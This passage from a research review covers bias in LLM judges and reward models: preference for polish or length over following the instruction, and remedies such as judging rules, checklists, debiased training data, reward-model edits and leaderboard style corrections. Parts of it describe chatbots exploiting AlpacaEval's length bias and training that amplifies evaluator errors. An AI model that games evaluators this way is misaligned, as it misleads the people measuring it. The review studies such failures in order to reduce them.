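
If familiarity or some other hidden influence sways a generative judge, its overall verdict may not follow from the reasons it gives. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for such gaps on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult chatbot requests. Four judges compared responses with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers looked for the weights that best predicted the overall verdict from the five separate ones:

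overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + … + b₅ × style + remainder.

A more flexible version added squares and products of the criteria. Even with the better version, the criteria couldn't explain 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 45% in GPT-3.5-Turbo's, 52% in QwQ-32B's and 71% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. When the last two models didn't reason before giving a verdict, the figures rose to about 60% and 87 to 91%.

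Familiarity could explain part of that remainder, but so could several harmless causes. The judging prompt included an instruction to consider how much each criterion should count for the type of question, so a careful judge would weight the criteria differently for a poem and a program. A formula with one set of weights would leave some of that variation unexplained. The researchers also recorded "no preference" when software couldn't extract an answer from the judge's text, which may have added noise.

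Scores on most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, which suggests that the judges scored every criterion from one overall impression, much as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their crowd workers. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality, because a stronger chatbot tends to be better in several ways at once. None of the five criteria explicitly covers whether the response did what the user requested, so a judge could apply them faithfully and still choose the landlord's letter for its completeness and style.

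## What makes evaluators attend to the instruction?

Evaluators attend more closely to the instruction when the judging prompt tells them to prioritize it over style, or when their training includes well-written responses that answer the wrong request. Adding a few explicit rules to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. Training a small judge on about 8,500 examples written for this purpose raised its accuracy on the same pairs from 63.7% to 76.3%. Other remedies only reduce the influence of specified surface features, such as length or bold type. They can keep polish from outweighing a violated instruction, but they don't teach the evaluator to detect the violation.

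### Judging prompts

Zeng and colleagues added three rules to LLMBar's default prompt. The judge must first consider how precisely a response carries out the instruction, then its helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. A response must contain exactly what the instruction requires. The order of the responses must not affect the verdict. Under these rules, the landlord's plain sentence should easily beat the four-paragraph letter, since most of the letter was not requested.

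The researchers then tried two additions. For *self-written criteria*, the judge reads only the instruction and writes up to three questions about what a good response must do, with the most important first. For "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4's questions were whether the response gives exactly three tips, whether they are relevant and beneficial, and whether it leaves out any further advice. For a *reference answer*, the judge writes its own response to the instruction. The questions, the answer or both go into the judging prompt alongside the two responses.

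The table gives GPT-4's percentage of correct choices on the four adversarial groups.

| Judging prompt | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| Rules | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Rules and criteria | 83.2 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Rules and reference answer | 80.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Rules, criteria and reference answer | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |

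Most of the gain came from the rules. They contain no information about any particular request, so GPT-4 must already have been able to recognise many of the wrong answers but had given the mismatch too little weight. This suggests bias more than inability, though the default prompt was also vague about what "better" meant. The criteria helped most on Neighbor and GPTInst, where the wrong response answers a different request. They seem to have hurt slightly on GPTOut, where the wrong response is a poor attempt at the right request, but the difference is only two or three of 47 pairs.

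Weaker judges gained less from being told what to prioritise. With the rules, PaLM 2's score rose from 60.7% to 65.2% and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's from 32.6% to 37.1%, while ChatGPT's fell from 32.0% to 30.6%. All three did better when they were also given the criteria and reference answer, but ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 still scored below chance, at 38.9% and 43.4%.

Several other changes did little. Worked examples in the prompt made no significant difference. Having GPT-4 judge the responses in both orders and reconcile any conflict made it more consistent but no more accurate than the rules alone. A discussion among several judges with different roles scored 78.9%.

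A reference answer can also help a judge that is simply unable to pick the correct response. On the base-9 addition problems, adding the criteria and reference answer to the rules raised GPT-4's accuracy from 21.3% to 93.5%, presumably because GPT-4 had to work out the sum before comparing the candidates. On word-level constraints, the same prompt changes raised its accuracy only from 46.6% to 55.6%. A reference answer can also mislead the judge if the judge's own answer is wrong or is only one of many good ones. Kumar and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their judge.

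### Checklists

Self-written criteria act as a short checklist, which limits the influence of polished writing by replacing one broad comparison with several narrow questions. For the boiler request, the questions might be whether the response is a single sentence, whether it gives the day, and whether it leaves out everything else. The letter fails on length and extra material, however graceful it is.

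In Zeng and colleagues' prompt, however, the questions only guide the judge, which gives one overall verdict and may still prefer the letter. In a stricter design, the judge marks each item separately and software counts the marks, so polish can affect the result only by changing a mark. On IF-RewardBench, a ready-made checklist helped Llama-3.3-70B more than Gemini-3-Flash, which was already much better at finding the requirements itself.

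A checklist can't test a requirement it omits. This is a particular problem when the judge writes its own list, because a judge that misreads the request will write the wrong questions. *RubricEval* found that checking items one at a time is more accurate than checking them all together, but this needs a separate call to the model for every item. Checklists also produce ties, which a developer could break by comparing writing quality, so that polish never outweighs a requirement the judge has correctly marked as broken.

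### Training on attractive answers to the wrong request

Judges trained on OffsetBias, the training set that accompanies EvalBiasBench, learn to reject responses that look good but don't do what was asked. Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a chosen bias, but it couldn't make them suitably difficult. Asking for particular kinds of mistakes worked better, and the team settled on two methods.

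*Off-topic pairs* are built like those in LLMBar's GPTInst group, except that GPT-4 also checks, in an extra call, that the two instructions differ in substance. The better response comes from GPT-3.5 or the original dataset. GPT-4 writes the worse one, which usually contains more concrete detail.

In *erroneous pairs*, the better response comes from an existing dataset. GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes the worse one, which is fluent but has a planned defect, such as a false fact, a missing part, irrelevant material or a departure from the instruction. For example, one response describes the kookaburra in convincing detail but states that it is native to Korea.

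The researchers discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data got right. They added the remaining 3,062 off-topic and 5,442 erroneous pairs to about 268,000 ordinary preference examples. The table shows how this affected the percentage of correct verdicts from a judge fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B.

| Training | EvalBiasBench | Empty reference | Nested instruction | LLMBar Neighbor | LLMBar GPTInst | LLMBar GPTOut |
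|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None as a judge | 51.2 | 61.5 | 41.7 | 32.1 | 44.0 | 55.3 |
| Ordinary data | 66.3 | 34.6 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary data and OffsetBias | 85.0 | 92.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 | 91.8 | 60.6 |

The extra pairs more than reversed the drop in empty-reference and nested-instruction scores that ordinary data had apparently caused. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench also rose, from 73.7% to 77.9%, so better detection of off-instruction answers didn't make ordinary judging worse.

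The off-topic pairs, about 1% of the training examples, account for the whole improvement on LLMBar. Over all LLMBar pairs, natural and adversarial, the judge scored 81.4% with both kinds of training pair and 67.2% without the off-topic ones, slightly below the 69.1% average of the judge trained only on ordinary data. The off-topic pairs resemble the mismatched examples in *RRM*, but the wrong responses in *RRM* answered random requests, so they are much easier to reject.

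Part of the LLMBar gain may arise because Park and colleagues altered instructions with nearly the same prompt as Zeng and colleagues. The score barely changed on GPTOut, whose wrong responses come from a different method. The empty-reference result is harder to explain this way, because neither method was designed to produce such cases.

The pairs could also teach a judge to distrust GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 wrote most of the worse responses while the better ones came from various sources. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and recommend it only as a supplement to other data. When they used it to retrain a reward model, the model's accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, but its score on EvalBiasBench's familiar-knowledge pairs fell from 11 to 7 out of 12.

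### Training on listed biases

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on the twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench. They used GPT-4o to write new rejected responses for existing preference pairs, each with a subtle mistake and an exaggerated surface feature. For biases that come from the comparison itself, such as the order of the responses, they changed the layout or context instead. They then used GPT-4o to check whether the chosen response was still better, and removed the 11.9% of additions that failed.

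A generative judge was trained in two stages. It first imitated GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples per bias. It then went through reinforcement learning, judging each pair several times and receiving 1 point for a correct verdict and a 0.5-point penalty for a badly formatted one.

For a reward model, the researchers used a *contrastive loss*, which compares the chosen response with all the rejected ones at once. If s₀ is the chosen response's score and s₁ to s_m are the scores of the rejected responses, then

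loss = −log [exp(s₀/τ) / (exp(s₀/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_m/τ))].

The temperature τ, here 0.5, controls how much score differences matter. With one rejected response and τ = 1, the loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the plain sentence scores 2, a clumsy rejected response 0 and a polished rejected letter 3. Without the letter, the loss is 0.02 and training barely changes the model. With the letter, the loss is 2.13 and training concentrates on the letter, which the model had ranked first because of its polish.

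The table compares this training with similar training on ordinary pairs. "Flipped" is the Bias Sensitivity Rate over all the biases that apply to the judge. JudgeBench tests judges on difficult questions with objectively correct answers. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Training | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Flipped | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 |
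| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | Bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Bias-aware | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 89.9 | 56.6 |

Bias-aware training cut the flips by half to two-thirds. General accuracy stayed about level on RewardBench but fell by 3 to 4 points on JudgeBench. The new loss may be responsible for the reward models' decline, because training the Qwen reward model on the new data with an ordinary pairwise loss reduced its flips to 14.4% and raised its JudgeBench score to 63.1%. A developer could get most of the benefit by changing only the data.

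The bias-aware judges may have learned to penalize polish instead of ignoring it, because the response with the exaggerated feature was always the worse one in their training data. They were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals. A judge that ignores surface features should do about equally well on both, as the most robust judges in the main experiment did. A judge that penalizes polish could mark down the gracious letter even when the landlord had asked for one.

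Zhou and colleagues also tested OffsetBias, which reduced the reward models' flips by only about 4 points. The contrast with the bias-aware data may arise because the two datasets treat different failures. OffsetBias contains thousands of pairs in which the attractive response answers the wrong request, while the bias-aware data, like JudgeBiasBench, combines listed features with faults of any kind.

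### Does it help to reason before the verdict?

Reasoning before the verdict made GPT-4 worse on LLMBar in 2023, but current judges that reason usually do better than those that don't. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a brief explanation first, its adversarial score with the rules fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. They observed that the explanations often leaned even more strongly towards the response with better surface quality.

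The published consistency figures show that this was only part of the problem. The table sorts the adversarial pairs by how each judge did when it saw each pair in both orders, and gives percentages averaged over the four groups.

| Judge, with the rules | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, verdict only | 76 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-4, explanation first | 70 | 17 | 12 |
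| PaLM 2, verdict only | 51 | 21 | 28 |
| PaLM 2, explanation first | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, verdict only | 23 | 49 | 28 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, explanation first | 14 | 36 | 49 |

GPT-4 became slightly more likely to prefer the wrong response in both orders of presentation, which fits Zeng and colleagues' account. PaLM 2 became less likely to do so, but its accuracy fell because most of its verdicts now depended on the order. LLaMA-2's accuracy rose by two points, but only because its verdicts became closer to random guesses.

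Newer evidence, by contrast, suggests that reasoning helps. Switching off reasoning made two judges worse on IF-RewardBench. Reasoning models were also among the hardest to sway on JudgeBiasBench, though Kimi-K2, which doesn't reason at length, resisted surface features just as well.

The main difference between the chat models used as judges in 2023 and reasoning models is probably how they learned to reason. The chat models were trained largely to write text that people liked, and their explanations can easily end up favoring the response that reads better. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, which reinforces reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Reasoning models also write much more, so they have room to count sentences or check each requirement.

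Zhou and colleagues' training experiments support this explanation. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts flipped after different kinds of training.

| Training of the generative judge | Flipped |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| Imitation of GPT-4o's reasoning | 26.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on ordinary pairs | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on bias-aware pairs, no imitation | 12.7% |
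| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on bias-aware pairs | 10.8% |

Training the judge to write explanations like GPT-4o's made almost no difference by itself. Rewarding correct verdicts helped, and it helped much more when the training pairs contained misleading features. In a further test, the judge first learned to give verdicts without reasoning and then received the same reinforcement learning, and 14.3% of its verdicts flipped. Imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the first stage instead lowered this to 12.1%, while imitating Gemini-2.0-Flash's lowered it only to 14.1%. The benefit of written reasoning ranged from nothing to about 3.5 points, depending on which model's reasoning the judge had imitated.

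### Tying the score to the instruction

If a response serves a request, a reader should be able to work out roughly what the request was. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, turn this idea into a training method called CARP. It lowers a response's reward when software can't reconstruct the prompt from it:

1. The researchers collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. The responses to a prompt share its purpose but differ in style.
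2. They converted each prompt into an embedding and each response into a list of active features inside a Llama model.
3. They trained a decoder, a simple linear formula, to predict the prompt's embedding from the response's features.
4. For any response, the squared distance between the predicted and the real embedding is its reconstruction error, s. A low error means that the response reveals the prompt well.

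The error then enters the Bradley-Terry loss, with a weight k:

loss = −log sigmoid((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r)).

The errors partly account for the labels, so the reward model learns a different score. Suppose the labels imply that the letter should score 1.3 points higher than the plain sentence, but the letter's weighted error is 2 points higher. The reward gap and the error gap must add up to 1.3, so the reward model learns to score the letter 0.7 points below the plain sentence. In general, its score approaches the ordinary score minus k times the error. The decoder is needed only during training.

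The most direct test compared two long, fluent versions of a response, one of which drifted slightly from the question. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. CARP improved the model's attention to the request, raising this to 64.2%, but the model still chose the drifting version in more than a third of pairs.

CARP also raised the 9B model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8% overall and from 63.4% to 68.9% on Chat Hard. *RRM*'s augmentation, which the team adapted to the same model and data, reached 85.9% and 68.0%. In a 2B model, CARP did better than *RRM* on Chat Hard but slightly worse overall.

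What the reconstruction error measures is less clear. The decoder gave a lower error to the original response than to a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of 300 pairs. The error therefore seems to rise when a rewrite adds padding or flattery, since a measure unaffected by style would give each version the lower error about half the time. Lu and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the decoder filters out style. The decoder also did no better than chance (48.7%) at telling responses people had chosen from those they had rejected. It may detect whether a response stays on topic but miss finer failures, such as breaking a word limit.

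The supporting proof assumes that style is independent of the prompt, but a request for a gracious letter calls for a particular style. Safety is another weak point because a refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic. The researchers switched the penalty off for about 7% of training pairs to limit this, but safety accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in the 9B model and from 83.2% to 79.1% in the 2B model.

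*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains an evaluator in two stages. In the first, the model learns to write two responses to each prompt, without labels showing which is better. Predicting a response is much easier with the prompt than without it, so this stage encourages the model, more than ordinary preference training does, to learn how prompts and responses correspond. In the second stage, the model sees a prompt with two responses and learns from preference labels to answer A or B.

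The second stage also uses *label smoothing*, which treats each label as 90% certain instead of 100%. Wang and colleagues show that, for two answers, this equals the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty on how far the preferred answer's score exceeds the other's. The penalty discourages overconfidence.

They trained several evaluators from Llama 3.1 8B on the same 400,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench.

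| Evaluator | Chat Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| Generative judge | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Generative judge with label smoothing | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| GRAM | 86.9% | 85.1% |

Label smoothing alone added less than a point, so learning to write responses first probably accounts for most of the gain. This first stage also reduced the need for labels. With 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, a reward model without it scored 56.5% on summarisation, while GRAM scored 71.6%.

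The Chat Hard result is indirect evidence of closer attention to the instruction, since that category includes LLMBar pairs. But writing responses also teaches a model what good responses usually look like, which could strengthen a preference for familiar text. Changing the instruction while keeping two responses fixed would show which effect is larger.

### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining is expensive, so some researchers correct a reward model after training. In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues change only the weights of the final linear layer, which computes the score from the model's last vector.

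They first find a direction C in this vector that varies with a listed feature such as length, formatting, confidence or flattery. To find it, they use natural differences between responses and rewrites that add or remove the feature. They then subtract part of that direction from the weights:

new w = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C.

Suppose the weights w are (3, 1) and the direction for length is (1, 0). With λ = 0.5 the weights become (1.5, 1), and with λ = 1 they become (0, 1), so this direction no longer affects the score. For each feature, the researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, software picks the features that most influence the scores, without knowing which responses people preferred.

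Across five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench's altered pairs. On Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with people's choice, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. Further training based on *RRM* raised accuracy by only 4 to 5 points on each test.

The Arena result also shows the limit of this approach, since reducing the influence of style only brought the models from far below chance to about chance. They had little else to use in predicting these votes. In the boiler example, if the whole 1.5-point lead for polish were removed, the evaluator that has learned only a tenth of the fit term would put the plain sentence ahead by 0.2 points. Any other irrelevant feature worth more than that would reverse the verdict. The edits also apply to every response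 in a dataset, including those written for someone who wanted a long or elaborate answer.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) present CIRM, a method that intervenes earlier in the network. They use 500 examples from RewardBench to find neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of the response's words that also appear in the instruction. When the model scores a new response, CIRM replaces the activity of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, with their median values, so the model processes every response as if it were typical in these respects.

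CIRM had little effect on accuracy. On RM-Bench, one reward model rose from 68.0% to 68.6% and the other fell from 71.3% to 71.2%. Penalizing length raised overall accuracy more, to 68.9% and 73.0%, but it made both models worse on pairs in which the more stylish response was the better one. Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as a way to avoid that trade-off, and it largely does, though mostly because it changes so few verdicts.

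CIRM's inclusion of word overlap could sometimes work against attention to the instruction, because a response can repeat the user's words without doing what they asked. But Park and colleagues found that repeating the instruction's wording didn't mislead most judges, and overlap is also a sign of relevance. For example, the landlord's plain sentence consists almost entirely of words from the request, while most of the letter does not.

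## What happens to rankings and models that rely on biased evaluators?

Biased evaluators rank chatbots too high when their answers are long or attractive, and training on the evaluators' scores makes such answers more common. In one test, telling a version of GPT-4 to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score on AlpacaEval from 50.0% to 64.3%. A statistical correction for length removed most of that rise, but such corrections adjust only for listed features, which don't include ignoring the instruction. In training, developers can instead reward a chatbot for meeting a checklist of requirements. In an experiment at Meta, this raised the share of responses that met every requirement from 51.4% to 58.1%.

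### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

In AlpacaEval, the chatbot under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested chatbot's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The developers originally did not correct for the judge's preference for long answers, because people had shown a similar preference in the data they examined. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that chatbots could exploit the judge's bias more than they probably could have exploited the same bias in people.

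Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(tested chatbot wins) = sigmoid(chatbot term + length term + instruction term).

The chatbot term captures how good the chatbot is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

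φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences),

where φ is a weight fitted separately for each chatbot. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. To get the corrected win rate, software sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot and instruction terms add up to −0.5, φ is 1.5, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 1.5 × 0.76 = 1.14, so the chatbot wins with probability sigmoid(0.64) = 0.65. Without the length term, the probability is sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.38.

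Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling chatbots to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Chatbot | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
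| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Before the correction, Claude 2.1 only matched a GPT-4 model by default but scored well above it when asked for more detail. The correction made the scores steadier, although asking for detail still raised Claude 2.1's score by 5 points. Some of that gain may be fair, since a detailed answer can include something useful that a concise one leaves out.

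The corrected ranking also agreed better with human votes. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. A Mistral chatbot whose answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's fell eight places. It used a reward model both in training and to choose the best of 16 answers.

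The chatbots that lost the most places were generally open models trained on preference data. Dubois and colleagues think these models may have exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. Their developers may not have intended this, because training with a reward model that had the same bias would also have made their responses longer.

### What the correction leaves out

A length correction has no effect when the two answers are equally long. Suppose one chatbot calculates the area of the cube in LLMBar's example, while another explains the general formula in the same number of words but more attractively. The length term is zero, so if the judge prefers the explanation, that preference stays in the ranking.

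The correction also doesn't depend on the length the user asked for. Each chatbot has one weight φ for all 805 instructions, so a four-paragraph letter gets the same correction whether the landlord wanted one sentence or four paragraphs. The correction removes the average advantage of long answers but adds no penalty for ignoring a request to be brief.

Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression can handle other biases, such as a preference for lists, if researchers add a term for each, but they can't add a term for a bias that nobody has noticed. Neglect of the instruction is harder to correct for, because software can count words or bullet points, but measuring compliance requires a judge that can recognise it. The researchers also reduced the problem of deliberate manipulation but did not eliminate it.

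Agreement with Chatbot Arena can't settle whether these omissions matter, because its voters may favour attractive answers too, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge.

### How leaderboards handle style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, corrects for style in its own ranking with much the same method. The votes come from people, but they matter for automated evaluators too, because developers train reward models on them. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced four features into the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking: length, headings, bold type and lists. LMSYS is the research group that created the site. For each feature, it calculated

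(amount in answer A − amount in answer B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

and then put the features on a common scale. If the landlord's plain sentence has 10 tokens and the letter 400, the length difference before rescaling is 390/410, or 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

Of the four style features, length had the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the other three. After controlling for all four, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These shifts may overstate the influence of style alone because, as LMSYS notes, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression can't separate the two effects.

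LMArena's correction for formatting and length left any advantage from tone in the scores. By April 2025, newer chatbots seemed more emotionally expressive, so LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the correction. Emoji made almost no difference once the other features were included, but a cheerful tone helped chatbots score higher. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

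Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they associated the wait with careful thought.

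These corrections are now routine but not universal. LLM Reference's rankings page, *Chatbot Arena*, lists the style-controlled version as the default view of Arena's text leaderboard in October 2026. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

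In 2026, Arena also introduced an optional ranking that measures one kind of substance directly. It gives factual accuracy a weight of 25% and human votes 75%. AI agents search the web to check the claims in each answer, and the answer whose claims are more likely to be true wins the factual comparison. Arena argues that good style is a legitimate part of communication, and that the greater danger is style that hides errors. But an answer can be accurate without addressing the request, like the general formula in the cube example, so the ranking relies on human votes to judge whether it does.

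Arena's leaderboard for AI agents comes closer to measuring compliance. Since September 2026, its steerability score has given agents credit for getting things right without the user having to correct them.

According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, on 30 July 2026 the site launched AutoEval, which uses a reward model instead of human votes to rank a new chatbot until enough people have voted. Arena trained the reward model on millions of human votes and tested it on chatbots released after its training data ended in April 2026. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with scores from live votes.

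The correlation is strong evidence that AutoEval predicts the human ranking, but weak evidence that its individual verdicts are correct. A reward model could sometimes choose a polished answer that doesn't do what the user asked and still rank chatbots correctly, if its mistakes were spread fairly evenly among them. It could also have learned the voters' preference for polish, which would raise the correlation. Arena's announcement includes no test of either possibility.

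### Why training magnifies a small bias

A ranking only records an evaluator's bias, whereas reinforcement learning changes the chatbot in response to it. The usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where the KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from that of the original model. A smaller β allows larger changes. The best solution to this objective has a simple form. If one kind of response scores higher than another by some lead, training multiplies the odds of producing the first rather than the second by exp(lead / β).

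Suppose the original chatbot answers the landlord with a polished letter 5% of the time and with a plain sentence otherwise. The table shows how often it would write a letter after training with β = 0.05, if all letters had one score and all plain sentences had another.

| Letter's lead in score | Probability that the evaluator's scores give the letter | Letters after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
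| 0.1 | 52% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 96% |

An evaluator with a lead of 0.3 barely favors the letter, yet the trained chatbot would almost always write it. Real training usually stops before reaching this solution, and developers may rescale the rewards, so the shift could be much smaller. But training would still push the chatbot toward any kind of response that it can produce and the evaluator overrates.

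Best-of-N can't change responses that much, but the ordinary evaluator in *RRM* still chose much longer answers than the one trained with mismatched examples.

Training a chatbot on an evaluator's scores also makes the evaluator's errors harder to predict from a benchmark, because the chatbot's responses shift towards whatever scores well while the benchmark's responses stay fixed. An error that affects one benchmark response in a thousand may affect a large share of the chatbot's responses by the end of training.

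### Does a good benchmark score predict good results?

RewardBench 2 was designed partly to answer this question. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories, and about 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users. In most categories, an evaluator must pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

Two categories concern instructions. For *precise instruction following*, Malik and colleagues added a checkable constraint to each of 160 requests, such as a ban on the letter "u". They used software to confirm that one response to each request met the constraint and three didn't, and checked by hand that meeting it hadn't made the right response worse in other ways. For *focus*, they followed LLMBar's approach and had a language model slightly alter 495 requests, so that the wrong responses answered the altered request instead of the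 original. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Evaluator | Precise instruction following | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 96.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 86.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 95.4 |

The reward models almost always rejected an answer to the wrong request but often missed a broken constraint. The focus category is probably easier than LLMBar's adversarial set, because it was not filtered for cases that misled a judge. Still, the results fit those from IF-RewardBench, where the first Skywork model also did poorly at detecting broken constraints.

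To find out whether RewardBench 2 predicts practical results, Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection, in which each model picks the best of 16 responses to a prompt. The chatbot Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote the responses to seven tests covering mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the responses they selected, so the scores account for about three quarters of the variation in accuracy.

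The benchmark predicted instruction following less reliably. Its scores correlated less closely with results on IFEval, which uses software to check whether instructions were followed, and its focus category predicted the practical results less well than most other categories did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the skills being fairly distinct. A developer who wants a chatbot to follow instructions therefore shouldn't rely on an evaluator's overall score.

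The results of reinforcement learning were harder to predict. The researchers trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and averaged its results on nine tests. The untrained chatbot scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, the chatbot did about as well as the DPO version.

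Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. They had been built on a different model from the chatbot, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, or trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. One possible reason is that a reward model scores unfamiliar responses less accurately, and training then steers the chatbot towards the ones it overrates. Malik and colleagues recommend using a good reward model's training recipe on one's own base model instead of downloading the top scorer.

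These experiments measured general ability, so they don't show how often the trained chatbots wrote something attractive that the user hadn't asked for.

### Rewarding complete checklists

A checklist can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, used this method to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick:

1. People wrote the training requests, and a fine-tuned copy of Maverick turned each one into a checklist.
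2. The chatbot in training wrote a response.
3. Another copy of Maverick, fine-tuned on human verdicts, judged each item on the checklist separately and explained its decision.
4. The chatbot received a reward of 1 if the response passed every item and 0 otherwise.

The landlord's letter would earn nothing as long as the judge noticed that it wasn't one sentence.

Both the checklists and the verdicts contained errors. The generated checklists matched expert-written ones with an F1 of 0.79, so they missed some requirements or added others. Fine-tuning raised the judge's F1 against human verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini (0.723).

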